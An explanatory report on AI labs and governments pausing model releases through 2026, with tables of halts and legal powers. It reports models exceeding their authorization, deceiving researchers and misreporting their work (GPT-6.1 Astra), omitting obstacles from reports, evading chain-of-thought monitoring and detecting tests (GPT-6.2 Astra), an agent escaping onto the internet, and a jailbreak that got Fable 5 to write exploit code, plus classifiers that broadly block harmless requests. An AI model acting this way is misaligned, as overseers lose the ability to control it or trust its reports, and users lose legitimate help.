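Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Even a leader that never pauses should therefore expect to lose its place soon. OpenAI's eleven-day pause took up less than a quarter of a typical lead, while Anthropic's six-week delay would take up most of one.

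How far a pause sets a company back also depends on whether the company makes up the lost time. Suppose two companies each release a model every 14 weeks and take turns, so that each leads for seven weeks at a time. One of them then pauses once, which delays all its later releases by the length of the pause.

| Length of the single pause | Weeks in the lead out of every 14 afterwards | Share of the time |
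|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 50% |
| 11 days | 5.4 | 39% |
| 2 weeks | 5 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 1 | 7% |

If the company never catches up with its old schedule after a six-week pause, it loses almost all its time in the lead. If it catches up by its next release, it loses six weeks in the lead only once. The example assumes that the rival changes nothing, which is the worst case for the company that pauses.

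Epoch AI's finding weakens the claim that a short pause lets a reckless rival take control of the technology. Companies have repeatedly lost and regained the lead since 2024. But the finding covers only models that outsiders could measure, and a company may be ahead in its own laboratory while it trails on the market. A lead may also become harder to overturn. Second Thoughts points out that only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for ordinary programming in the spring of 2026, so the company with the best model could use it to build the next one faster. If that advantage grows, a six-week pause will set a company back further than the record since 2024 suggests.

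Short leads put pressure on safety testing too. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead would now change hands three or four times in six months.

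## Who has stopped releases, and who has the power to

Between February 2019 and December 2026, developers and governments publicly halted AI models or their training at least sixteen times. The table can't include models that companies shelved without announcing it.

| Date | What stopped | Stated reason | Who decided | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 | Spam, impersonation and fake news | OpenAI | Nine months | Full release |
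| 2022 | Release of the first Claude | Fear of setting off a race | Anthropic | Until March 2023 | Release, after ChatGPT |
| November 2022 | Meta's science model Galactica | Fabricated answers | Meta | Permanent | No return of the public demo |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy and missing age checks | Italy's data protection authority | About four weeks | Return with new privacy controls |
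| April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o | Flattery | OpenAI | Permanent | Return to an earlier version |
| July 2025 | Release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model | More safety tests | OpenAI | Under four weeks | Release in August |
| July 2025 | Text replies by xAI's chatbot Grok on X | Antisemitic posts | xAI | Days | Return after changes to its instructions |
| April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Anthropic | Permanent | Release of Fable 5 nine weeks later |
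| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | US Commerce Department | 19 days for Fable 5 | Return with more restrictions |
| June 2026 | Public launch of GPT-5.6 | US security concerns | OpenAI, at the government's request | Weeks | Wider release in July |
| August 2026 | Some frontier training at OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Restart under stricter controls |
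| August 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability | OpenAI | Weeks | Release in September, with limits on hacking functions |
| August 2026 | Release of GLM-5.3's weights | Hacking ability | Z.ai | Two weeks | Release as open weights |
| September 2026 | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent's escape onto the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | Restart without internet access |
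| September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority and reporting its work poorly | OpenAI | Permanent | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Protection against theft, and alignment | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Still paused in December |

Companies made thirteen of these decisions on their own. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, and governments ordered the other two halts. Apart from Anthropic's current delay, none of the halts since 2025 kept the public waiting more than about nine weeks for the same model or a successor.

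### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block broadly, including many harmless requests, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

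Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

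According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An administration official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release before it resorted to export controls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic hadn't taken a request to fix the problems seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic disputes part of this, saying the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

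The other company was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards. They had found prompts that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought the US government had far too little reason to recall Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for jailbreaks this narrow, no frontier developer could release anything new, since every known safeguard has some gap.

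Anthropic's later tests support its side of the argument. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the technique added almost no risk, because a foreign intelligence service could have done the same work with Kimi. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only one technique. Anthropic also expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities and be much more dangerous with this model than with a weaker one. The government's worry was therefore reasonable, but it had poor evidence that the worry had already come true.

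The suspension disrupted businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software, even those with only American staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some businesses might not know which of their tools used the model, and that switching to another could require new checks of contracts and data rules. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off other countries a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI.

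On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The model came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more ordinary coding and debugging requests than before, and Anthropic passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic is right about the original technique, the new classifier made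 the product somewhat worse for customers while taking almost nothing away from attackers.

Besides a classifier, the government got Anthropic to agree to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Sobhan reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

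Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people could learn it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale might have given both sides something more specific to argue about in June than whether a jailbreak existed, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

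### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model didn't reliably stay within its scope and authorization, and didn't report properly to users on the work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness". For example, an agent asked to update a budget may find that it isn't allowed to open one of the files. A lazy agent gives up, while one that is too persistent may use a password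 it found somewhere else. By making the model more persistent, OpenAI may also have made it more likely to overstep.

OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 50 days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and, because the cancelled release had been planned for October, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date. For customers, the cancellation was much like a short delay.

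GPT-6.2 Astra still had trouble with one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. GPT-6 Astra was the last Astra model OpenAI had released, and the comparison doesn't include the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be a big improvement on that model. OpenAI hasn't said how much better the reporting had to be for release.

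In other respects GPT-6.2 Astra looks riskier than the model OpenAI released in September. It was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. It is also OpenAI's first released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small approved group. Zvi credits the company with reporting this plainly but doesn't expect the precautions to be enough when it matters most.

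OpenAI was willing to cancel one launch, but no outsider knows what standard the next model had to meet, or whether the company would have held it back too if a fix had taken six months.

### Which harms were behind the halts

Misuse, the first of the three harms that OpenAI named in 2023, was the reason for seven of the sixteen halts. GPT-2, Mythos Preview, the Fable suspension, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 are clear cases. The gpt-oss delay is probably another, since OpenAI mainly worried that attackers could retrain the model.

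Only Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude was mainly about avoiding a race, and Amodei gave that explanation afterwards. Nobody on the list stopped anything because of lost jobs. The GPT-4o and Grok reversals did respond to social harm, but it was harm that users could see within days and the developer could reverse.

Some of the remaining reasons don't fit any of the three harms. Galactica produced false information, and Italy was concerned about privacy. More importantly, OpenAI stopped three times between August and September 2026 because its models had done things they weren't supposed to do. Anthropic's pause in November was also partly about alignment, and partly about theft, which can lead to misuse.

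OpenAI's 2023 essay listed the three harms only as examples, and it discussed the danger of misaligned AI elsewhere. But anyone using the list to predict when OpenAI would stop would have watched criminals, the job market and rival companies, and missed that danger, which was the reason for most of its stronger halts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a category for loss of control, which includes models evading the controls of their developer or user. It sets out three tiers of ability, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The tiers also describe a model's abilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. A model with modest abilities could fall below every tier and still behave too badly to be released.

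### What the law allows

Governments have two legal powers to stop a release of this kind of model. Most other rules require companies to publish information or keep their promises.

| Rule | Can a government use it to stop a release? | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, for foreign users | Require a licence before foreigners get access |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Lets the European Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
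| EU Code of Practice | No | Commits companies that sign it to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | No | Requires safety frameworks, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, as amended | Will require similar disclosures from January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Invites companies to give the government early access |
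| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Records voluntary promises about internal controls and auditors |

Lutnick's order probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The Commerce Department can use that law to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and has often done so for chip sales to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay in the Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, because Lutnick had required a licence for the models themselves, while export rules cover the release of technology. The department has said that potential access alone isn't a release.

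Export controls are an odd way to stop a launch, whether or not the courts would uphold this order. Lutnick barred only foreign users, but Anthropic halted access for everyone because it couldn't tell them apart from Americans. A company that checked every customer's passport could have kept selling Fable 5 in the United States. If a model were too dangerous for Americans to use as well, export controls couldn't keep it from them.

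The EU's power is a better fit. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also evaluate the model first, and a provider that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, and none of the halts in the table came from them. A company can still launch a model without asking the Commission. The powers also apply only to the EU market, so a recall there wouldn't stop a criminal in the United States from using the model.

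The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and otherwise to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Of these texts, the Code comes closest to a rule about when to stop, but each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

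OpenAI turned that promise into a commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. It also says it will document why it accepted the risk and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that judgment. Those conditions would be the most useful thing OpenAI could publish on the question it left open in 2023, because readers would know in advance what should change its decision.

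California's SB 53 doesn't let the state block a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. OpenAI's commitment still has some legal force under the law, because developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks. But a $1 million fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a standard that OpenAI itself wrote.

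New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments appear to have removed the ban. The law now mostly requires disclosure, including incident reports within 72 hours. The ban would have given courts grounds to review release decisions, though they would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

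The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements for everything except export controls. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives no official the power to stop a launch.

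Voluntary requests are harder to refuse, however, when the government has just shown what it can do to a company that says no. Anthropic wouldn't pause its release in June and lost both models for weeks. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Sobhan writes that the government requested the limit, while *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". Altman said only that the process wasn't quite the best one.

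### Companies or governments

Companies know the most about their models and can act fastest. OpenAI began reversing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and it could judge GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour because its staff had tested the model. A regulator would have needed access, expertise and time to reach the same conclusion.

The company deciding whether to stop a release also earns the money from going ahead, and it can change its standard between one model and the next, as may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a welcome sign but wanted independent, government-approved regulators to verify safety. Outside auditors would help, but they can't stop a launch unless somebody gives them that power.

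Governments have no product to sell and can bind every company at once, but officials might use this power against companies they dislike, or use it without good evidence. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Four months later, another department shut down Anthropic's best models without giving the company written evidence. Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order may have been unrelated to the earlier dispute, but the government explained so little that outsiders had no good way to rule out a connection.

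This objection is mostly to how the government used its power in June, so a better law could answer much of it. The law could require officials to publish their evidence, except for details that would help attackers, and to give the company a chance to reply. In an emergency, officials could act first, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless a court or an independent panel renewed it. Under such a law, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to explain why the same flaws were not a problem when Kimi found them.

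Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it switched its models off, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Company discretion is harder to fix in the same way. A company can make a bad release less likely by publishing its standards, inviting assessors and giving its safety staff a veto, but its leaders can still withdraw any of these measures when a launch is at stake.
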